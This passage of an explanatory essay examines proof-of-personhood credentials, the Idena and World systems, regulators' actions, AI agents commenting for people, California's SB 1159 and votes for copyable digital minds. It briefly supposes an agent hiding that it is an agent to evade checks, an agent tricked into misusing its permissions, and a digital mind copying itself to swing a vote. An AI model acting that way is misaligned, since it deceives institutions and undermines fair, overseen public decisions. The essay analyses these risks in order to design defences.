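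Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. In all 31, accounts made transactions simultaneously or in sequence, and their earnings went to the operator, which suggests that the operator held the accounts' keys. Based on transfers between pools, the researchers counted 23 separate operators. In May 2022 they controlled at least 40 percent of Idena's accounts, and the largest three controlled about 19 percent, or nearly 3,000 accounts.

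Blockchain records can't show what the account holders understood. Some may have knowingly handed over their keys for convenience, although Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt this because they found no advertising for such a service and no complaints from its customers. This makes little difference to a vote, because whoever has the keys can cast the votes or have an AI agent cast them for every account. Nikulin co-founded Idena and Berman held its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

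#### Credentials for sale

Idena made accounts difficult to sell by locking 20 percent of each account's rewards. Anyone with the account's key could withdraw this money, but doing so destroyed the account. A seller could therefore take a buyer's payment, withdraw the locked money and leave the buyer with nothing. Operators avoided this problem by hiring people instead of buying their accounts.

World's credentials have reportedly been easier to sell. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a May 2023 CoinDesk report that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites were offering verified World accounts, with credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Other critics alleged that the price was $30. These reports concern an early version of the system and don't show how many credentials were sold.

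A market in credentials makes an attack possible, but at a higher cost than before. Each credential allows only one entry per consultation, so 4,001 entries require the credentials of 4,001 people. At $30 each, they would cost $120,030 instead of $40. Hiring people at Idena's rates of $2 to $14 would cost about $8,000 to $56,000. A firm that expects to gain $1 million from defeating the tax rule could afford either. But it would have to recruit thousands of people without any of them telling a reporter, which is much harder than opening thousands of email accounts.

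#### Safeguards against sale and coercion

Repeated checks raise the price further. Someone who buys a credential for $30 and uses it in 20 votes pays $1.50 per vote. If every vote requires a new check, the buyer has to find and pay the original holder 20 times. World's app can do such a check by comparing a live selfie with the image the Orb took. However, World acknowledges in its white paper that it can't be certain a user's phone is running the right code. Idena's experience shows that people will come back for every check if someone pays them.

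Another safeguard is to let people cancel a credential and get a new one. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this a key defence against coercion, citing Buterin's 2023 essay on biometric proof of personhood. If the seller can have the issuer cancel the old key, the buyer has paid for a credential that could stop working at any time. A voting site can also let people vote again and count only their last vote, as Estonia does in its online elections. This helps someone whose employer watches them vote, but not someone who is happy to take the money or doesn't know that their account has a vote.

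Idena had more success limiting groups' votes. From March 2021, operators could declare their accounts as a pool, which saved them the cost of running separate software for each account but gave the whole pool only one vote. By May 2022 the large pools had about 61 percent of accounts and 2.4 percent of votes, while people outside any pool had 27 percent of accounts and 89 percent of votes. The operators accepted this because they wanted the rewards more than the votes, but someone hiring people to sway a consultation would have no reason to declare them as a group.

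The fourth premise is too strong, because credentials can't guarantee that each person controls their own vote. But they can make each extra entry cost about as much as hiring a person, which is enough to deter some attackers.

### The costs of a requirement

#### People without credentials

Requiring proof of personhood shuts out real people along with agents. Many people have no official identity document. Buterin adds that stateless people can't get a passport and that an injury can make a biometric scan impossible. Other people have no smartphone or live far from the nearest credential issuer.

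These exclusions can change a result. Suppose the leading side has a share p of all genuine participants. If a share e of the participants can't get a credential, and a share s of those people support the leading side, the requirement reverses the result when

e(2s − 1) > 2p − 1.

In a consultation of 20,000 people that splits 51 to 49, requiring proof of personhood could reverse the result even if every entry is real. If 10 percent of participants have no credential and 61 percent of them support the leading side, excluding them removes 1,220 of its supporters and 780 from the other side. The leading side falls from 10,200 to 8,980 and the other from 9,800 to 9,020, so the side with less support wins. With a 60 to 40 split, the same exclusions would leave the leading side well ahead. Pew Research Center found a similar problem in polling, where removing respondents who didn't match a voter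 file increased error.

#### Regulators' orders against World

Data protection authorities in several countries have objected to World's iris scans. Torpey describes orders in Hong Kong, Kenya and the Philippines, and lists action by authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia. In March 2024, Portugal ordered World to stop collecting data, and in May 2025, Indonesia suspended it.

Colombia has gone furthest. In October 2025, its regulator ordered World to close its operation there permanently. It upheld the order on June 18, 2026, and World cannot appeal again, according to Radio Santa Fe's *SuperIndustria confirma cierre definitivo en Colombia de World Foundation* (2026). World must also delete everything it collected there, according to Zapata Quinchía's *SIC dejó en firme el cierre de Worldcoin y Tools for Humanity* (2026).

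In Spain, a court upheld an earlier temporary ban on World. After the ban, World announced age checks and a way for people to delete their iris codes, according to *Worldcoin zobowiązuje się do zaprzestania działalności w Hiszpanii*, from UODO, the Polish data protection authority. World then planned to reopen in Barcelona in February 2026. The company said users would now have direct control of their biometric data, according to a document from Spain's regulator, the AEPD (2026). The AEPD nevertheless warned on February 13 that the scans could break EU data protection law. The warning was neither a fine nor a finding that World had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks*. Three days later, the AEPD announced that the relaunch was on hold, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy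 concerns, DPA says* (2026).

| Place | Main objection | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Collecting face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive" | Order to stop, May 2024 |
| Kenya | World obtained consent by offering tokens | Court order to delete the data, May 2025 |
| Philippines | Tokens were an "undue influence" on consent | Order to stop, October 2025 |
| Spain | The scans could break EU data protection law | Warning and postponed relaunch, February 2026 |
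| Colombia | World broke the data protection law | Permanent closure upheld, June 2026 |

The authorities in Kenya and the Philippines objected to the payments. An issuer that paid nobody would avoid that objection, and operators like Idena's would have no rewards to collect, but it would probably enrol people more slowly. Hong Kong's objection is harder to avoid because it concerns the collection of the images themselves. All of these orders are about one company's biometric system, so they provide little evidence about credentials based on documents or gatherings.

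#### The issuer's power

If every consultation relied on one issuer, that issuer could shut a person out of all of them. It could also invent voters, as could anyone who hacked it. Buterin gives the example of a hostile intelligence agency that prints millions of false identities.

Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* objects that Sam Altman is selling the solution to a flood of bots while also making the AI that powers them. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to let one company decide who may take part in public life, though it doesn't show that World's checks are unreliable.

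Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that an issuer's power also grows with its network. Once votes and payments depend on a credential, people who distrust the issuer may join anyway because they would lose too much by staying out. Employers could add to this pressure. Torpey reports that World offers to put Orbs in companies' offices so that employees can enrol for its video-call service. Employees may find it hard to refuse a scan even if it is optional.

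#### Anonymous speech and linked accounts

Buterin worries mainly that people will lose the ability to keep separate identities. An average person can open about five Google accounts, and use one for work and another to discuss an illness. If a service accepts only one account per credential, that person has to either stay silent about the illness or discuss it under the account they use for work. This matters most on social networks. Nobody needs a second account in a consultation that accepts one entry from each person.

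Coercion is a danger in consultations too. An employer who makes an accountant hand over her private key can calculate her nullifier (the code that exposes repeat use) for every past consultation. The employer can then find her comments wherever the nullifiers are public. If she had used separate email accounts, the employer would have had to discover each one. Buterin suggests a design in which the service must help compute the nullifier, so the key alone isn't enough. This makes coercion harder but doesn't prevent it, and the service has to stay online.

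*Cryptographic Personas* (Thomas, Kempinski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that discussion sites let people post under as many unlinkable identities as they like, while still holding them to the community's rules. This protects anonymous speech better than a single account does, but it doesn't work for counting people, because a reader can't tell whether ten personas belong to ten people.

#### Several issuers

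Accepting credentials from several issuers excludes fewer people and reduces the power of any one issuer. Someone whose injured eyes can't be scanned may have a passport, and a stateless person may know people who can vouch for them. IPTF's *Resilient Plural Identity*, published on an Ethereum website, argues for combining different kinds of evidence because each has weaknesses. Passports are hard to fake but create legal obligations for sites that accept them, while email accounts are cheap but easy to create in bulk.

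Buterin would drop the strict limit of one identity per person. Ideally, he argues, the cost of N identities should be proportional to N². If the first cost one cent, five would cost 25 cents and 4,001 would cost about $160,000. People could then keep a few pseudonyms, but one actor could not afford thousands. He thinks a mix of issuers would come close to this pricing, since most people have a few forms of identification and each additional one takes more effort to get. The approach would stop working if one issuer had nearly the whole market.

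However, the price rises only when the same person gets more identities. If a firm hired 4,001 people, each could get a first identity for a cent. Even a few identities per person can change a close count, as can happen when a website accepts several issuers.

#### Voluntary credentials and separate totals

An institution can make credentials voluntary, accept every entry, and publish separate totals for entries with and without a credential. Suppose 4,000 commenters with credentials favour the tax rule by 60% to 40%, while 16,000 comments without credentials oppose it by 80% to 20%. A reader can see that the overall majority against the rule depends on unverified comments. An agent bloc without credentials can't affect the verified total, and nobody loses the chance to comment.

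The reader still can't tell why the two totals differ. Agents may have written many of the unverified comments, or people who distrust credential issuers may also distrust new taxes. Readers might also ignore the unverified total, which would pressure people to get a credential after all.

### A comment docket, a panel and a quadratic vote

The case for requiring credentials is weakest for federal comment dockets, because the agency has to answer arguments regardless of how many comments it receives. A requirement could turn away the only person who knows why a rule won't work, to protect a count the agency doesn't need. It also wouldn't stop false names, because an anonymous credential doesn't contain a name. A lobbyist could use one to file a comment in someone else's name, though only once per consultation. If officials or reporters are likely to count the comments anyway, publishing separate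 totals would give them better information with much less burden.

The case is stronger for opt-in panels, because a pollster needs each respondent to be a different person. Panel members already give the company enough information to get paid, so they have less anonymity to lose, and one check at enrolment can cover many surveys. A requirement would stop a firm from opening accounts under invented identities, but not from renting real members' accounts. The panel would also need to check whether people without credentials hold different views, perhaps by admitting some of them another way and comparing their answers. Because a poll isn't binding, a pollster who is unsure whether to count unverified respondents can publish the results with and without them.

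The case is strongest for a quadratic vote that releases money automatically. The voting rule depends on knowing which votes come from the same person, and no official reviews the result before it takes effect. Publishing two totals wouldn't help, because the software has to act on one of them. A private organisation can also tell people about the requirement before they join, which makes exclusion less serious than in a public consultation.

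But a binding result is also worth more to an attacker, so hired account holders are a bigger threat. If credits cost $1 each, 100 votes cost $10,000 from one account, but only about $101 from 100 accounts if each extra account costs one cent. If each account requires a credential and hiring a person costs $14, the cheapest plan is to hire 24 people and cast four votes from each of 25 accounts, including the attacker's own. This costs $400 in credits and $336 in wages. The requirement makes the attack about seven times as expensive, but $736 is still much less than $10,000. The organisation would also need a defence against real people who vote together. Gitcoin, for example, gives less weight to donors who tend to support the same projects.

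## Agents that speak for a real person

A personhood credential can show that a real person is behind a comment, but not how much of the comment is hers. Many people will want an agent to take part for them, as some DAO designers already propose. This is delegation: a person, called the principal, authorises something else to act on her behalf. It comes in degrees, which a café owner's dealings with the tax authorities can illustrate:

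| Degree of delegation | What the agent does | What the café owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling help | Corrects her letter | Writes the letter and sends it |
| Approved draft | Writes the letter | Explains her view, reads the draft and sends it |
| Standing instruction | Objects to every proposal that would raise taxes on small shops | Gives the instruction once |
| Delegated judgement | Studies each proposal, works out what she would think of it and comments | Switches the agent on |

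Some real tools don't fit into a single row of the table. A columnist in Computer Weekly described an agent that, after one click, would have written and submitted an appeal against a council tax band (the valuation that sets a British household's local tax) for about 12 pence. The columnist would have chosen to appeal but would never have seen the letter.

### When an entry stops being the person's own

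One possible test of whether an agent speaks for a person is whether that person consented. This test rules out comments filed in someone's name without their permission, and it settles who is responsible for what the agent files. But consent can be so broad that it reveals nothing about the person's views. If a café owner lets her agent comment on any subject, she has consented to a comment on fishing quotas, which she may never have thought about.

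A stricter test is whether the person read the text before the agent submitted it. An agency could check this by asking her to confirm each comment. However, people often sign form letters without reading them closely, and someone with little legal knowledge may not be able to judge a legal argument even after reading it. Reading is also unnecessary for simple views, since someone who tells an agent to vote against every tax rise knows how it will vote.

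Whether a person would endorse her agent's entry after thinking it over is the test closest to what a poll tries to measure. This test is too permissive on its own, since a neighbour who guessed her opinion correctly could file a comment in her name. It is also hard to apply, because she may agree with a persuasive letter only after reading it.

Agents that predict people's views could also get a count wrong while being right about nearly everyone. Suppose the public supports a rule by 51 to 49 and everyone's agent votes for them. If the agents mistake 5 percent of supporters for opponents and make no other errors, the count shows 48.45 percent in favour, which reverses the result even though the agents voted correctly for more than 97 percent of people. If they also mistook 5 percent of opponents for supporters, the count would show 50.9 percent in favour. Errors therefore distort the count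 most when they favour one side, and agents that share a model are likely to err in the same direction.

A reasonable test of whether an entry speaks for a person is whether she consented to it and endorses what it says. The best evidence that she endorses the text is that she has read it herself. Spelling help and approved drafts normally pass. An entry made under a standing instruction passes for the view in the instruction, but not for details the agent adds. The café owner does object to higher taxes on shops, but she has not claimed that this rule would cost her $3,000 a year unless she has checked the figure. Under delegated judgement, the entry is only a prediction of her view, so a pollster shouldn't record it as her answer.

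### More entries without invented people

AI agents can multiply submissions even if every person they speak for is real and willing. In Britain, Hannah and Paul George built a service called Objector after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a plan near their home in Kent. It scans a planning application for grounds for objection, ranks them by impact, and produces letters, speeches and videos aimed at councillors. This description comes from a Guardian report quoted in *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

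A letter from Objector is an approved draft if the user reads it before sending it. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes a British service that automatically sends a person's objection to every project under review, which would be a standing instruction. Standing instructions can leave a planning office with far more letters. If 200 residents each object to one plan, the office gets 200 letters, but if they each have an agent object to all 1,000 plans it handles in a year, it gets 200,000.

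#### The fivefold rise in complaints to the CFPB

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, attributes a fivefold rise in complaints to ordinary people using AI rather than to bad actors, and credits this finding to Schmitz's research. But Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claims about the surges they collected. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, dates the rise to 2022–2025 and notes that the research does not establish its cause.

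The agency's own numbers support the size of the increase. The CFPB received 1,657,600 complaints in 2023, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). For 2022, the consumer advocacy group NCLC (2026) cites 978,000 complaints about credit reporting, 75 percent of the total. The total was therefore about 1.3 million, a fifth of the 2025 figure.

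The cause is much less certain. Complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The later growth was also concentrated in credit reporting, where complaints rose about sixfold between 2022 and 2025, while all others together rose about two and a half times. If easier writing were the whole explanation, the other complaints should have risen about as fast.

The CFPB blames "bad actors" who use language models and agents to send duplicate and spurious complaints. In a press release covered by PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*, it also named social media influencers and credit repair firms, which charge people to get damaging entries removed from their credit records. Mullins, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says these firms account for 95 to 98 percent of complaints to credit bureaus. NCLC disputes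 that they explain the volume of complaints and blames widespread errors in credit reports.

Companies returned about 9 percent of the complaints they received in 2025 because they suspected fraud or an unauthorised sender. One credit bureau made more than 90 percent of these returns, so the figure depends heavily on that company's judgement. A complaint from a credit repair firm isn't necessarily fake. The law that governs the CFPB counts an agent or representative acting for an individual as a consumer, so a customer can have a firm complain for them. The fivefold rise is real, but nobody has shown how much of it came from people using AI to make honest complaints.

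### Effort as a signal of how much people care

Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that public participation relies on people making some effort, which shows that their opinions matter to them. If AI eliminates that effort, he asked, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

If people write only when an issue is worth the effort, 500 letters that took two hours each show that 500 people thought the issue worth at least two hours of their time. When an agent writes each letter in seconds, 500 letters may come from people who barely have a preference.

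Making comments effortless to write can also change which side appears to be ahead. Suppose 600 café owners would lose heavily under the tax rule, while 2,000 other residents mildly favour it. If writing a comment takes two hours, only the café owners write, and the docket looks unanimously opposed. If it takes no effort, supporters outnumber them by more than three to one. The docket reflects who cares most in the first case and which view is more common in the second, but an official who doesn't know how much effort the comments took can't tell which it reflects.

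The usual reply is that effort was never a fair measure of how much people care, because the same letter takes some people much longer than others. A retired lawyer might write a letter in half an hour, while a care worker with two jobs and limited English might need six. If the issue is worth 33 minutes of the lawyer's time and five and a half hours of the care worker's, he will write and she won't, even though she cares ten times as much.

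Some evidence suggests that AI brings in people who would otherwise find the process too difficult. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied people who sue in US federal courts without a lawyer, and estimated that 13.9 percent of recent complaints not written on a standard form showed signs of AI drafting. These complaints came disproportionately from apparent first-time filers. Some of these filers might have sued without AI, so the estimate doesn't show how many people AI brought in.

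Easier filing also moves work from the sender to the reader. Schmitz and colleagues report that German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, have received AI-written submissions of more than 4,000 pages. They found that people there now challenge refused claims more often, but found no evidence that the challenges are more likely to succeed.

Making participation harder again would restore both the signal and its bias. In February 2026 the CFPB added pages of warnings to its complaint site. Critics quoted in *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, in National Mortgage News, feared that the warnings would mostly deter older people and low-income families, but a credit repair firm can use software to click through them.

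Officials can instead ask people directly how strongly they feel. People can freely exaggerate their answers, but a quadratic vote that gives everyone the same number of credits makes them choose which issues to spend the credits on. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* proposes that five to ten offices in the US House of Representatives test bridging-based software on letters from constituents. It says that "Volume buys nothing", but the simulated attacks on Community Notes suggest that accounts posing as opponents might still gain influence.

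### California's SB 1159

Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1159 in February 2026, and the governor signed it on September 30. Nobody voted against it in either house's final vote, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Most California bills take effect on January 1 of the year after they are signed.

The law changes seven statutes on public records, open meetings, rulemaking, environmental review and coastal planning so that "person", "member of the public" and similar terms do not include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots. The Assembly committee pointed out that no agency currently treats AI systems as people, so it was unclear what this would change.

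Two groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they feared that officials could dismiss a real person's comment by declaring that AI had made it. To prove otherwise, commenters might have to reveal who they are, although Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias. The committee responded with amendments that became the most important parts of the law:

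- People may use AI, including agents, for their own dealings with an agency if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".
- Nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a person contacted an agency or appeared before it.

KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026) described an earlier version of the law. The enacted law doesn't generally let agencies ignore AI-written comments, because a resident who sends one letter written by a chatbot is still a member of the public. At ordinary volumes, AI spelling help and AI drafts that the person approves are clearly allowed. A standing instruction to object to plans on one street is probably allowed too, but an instruction to object to every plan in the state probably isn't. The law doesn't directly address delegated judgement, because the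 exception depends on how much a person files, not on whether the person or the agent formed the view.

The ban on pretending would apply to a firm that had AI agents comment under invented names, but not to someone who did the same with an ordinary script. The ban might not have covered the South Coast emails, because CiviClick denies using AI for them. The new section also sets no penalty.

Agencies may also use the detection tools that California requires large AI developers to provide. The committee describes that requirement as covering images, audio and video, so the tools might expose a fake speaker at an online hearing, but officials would need another way to check a letter. The law also does not limit the total number of comments, so if a million residents each had an agent send one letter, every letter would fall within the exception.

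### Proof of whom an agent acts for

To limit how much each person files, an agency has to know which agents act for the same person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes authenticated delegation, which lets a website verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that this human has permitted what it is doing.

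A consultation could use it as follows:

1. The café owner signs a digital authorisation that identifies her agent and sets its scope, such as one comment on the tax rule before the closing date.
2. The agent presents the authorisation along with the comment.
3. The website checks the signature, the scope and the date.
4. The website records that her comment has arrived. If another of her agents turns up, the website rejects its comment or replaces the first one.

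The last step ensures that one person's agents count only once, but only if that person can't sign under several identities. South and colleagues suggest linking authorisations to email accounts, a stronger form of digital identity, or accounts within an organisation. Email accounts would not prevent someone from using several identities, but with a personhood credential the website could store the principal's nullifier, which would be the same for all 300 of a lobbyist's agents.

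The authorisation can also show how much the person delegated. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol for payments by agents, in which a hash ties the user's signed permission to the exact contents of the purchase. If the café owner signed a hash of her final letter, the website could verify that she had approved those exact words, though not that she had read them. If she gave her agent a standing instruction instead, she would sign only that instruction. An agency could then publish separate totals for comments whose final text was approved and comments sent under a standing instruction.

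An agent might also misuse a broad permission, or someone might trick it into doing so. *Provable Authority* therefore proposes credentials that work only once, after a check against the principal's overall limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes another safeguard, in which a separate custodian holds the reusable credentials instead of the agent, checks each request against the permission and carries it out.

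None of this identifies an agent that hides that it is an agent. The café owner's agent could skip the authorisation, log in with her password and type like a person. If the website also accepts comments without credentials, a firm's agents can submit comments that way. To prevent this, the website would have to require a credential from everyone, including people who write their own comments.

### Votes for minds that can be copied

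Counting all of a person's agents as one makes sense if the agents have no interests of their own. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that future digital minds with their own interests could have claims to resources and influence at least as strong as a human's. They warn that ignoring those claims could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

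If every mind gets one vote, a digital mind could change the result of a vote by copying itself. Software can do this in minutes, while a new human voter takes about 18 years to raise. Suppose people vote 12,000 to 8,000 for a proposal, and a digital mind with the right to vote opposes it. If it makes 4,000 copies of itself and they all vote as it does, the proposal loses by one vote. Proof of uniqueness doesn't help, because none of the voters is fake. If the original deserved a vote because of what it can feel or want, each copy seems to deserve one for the same reason.

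In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

The rule could instead divide the original's vote among its copies. Copying would then add no votes, just as splitting tokens across more addresses adds none in a DAO. But the copies might come to disagree after years apart, and each would have 1/4,001 of a vote despite having as much at stake in the society as anyone else. Someone could also avoid the rule by building new minds instead of copying an old one. Alternatively, digital minds could have a fixed share of all votes, regardless of their number. This would protect humans from being outnumbered, but whichever digital mind copied itself fastest would control that share.

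A state could keep votes equal by regulating the creation of minds, for example by requiring a licence for each new one that will be able to vote. It would then decide who may reproduce, a power that liberal societies don't accept over humans. It would also have to decide whether minds created in places without such limits could move in and vote.
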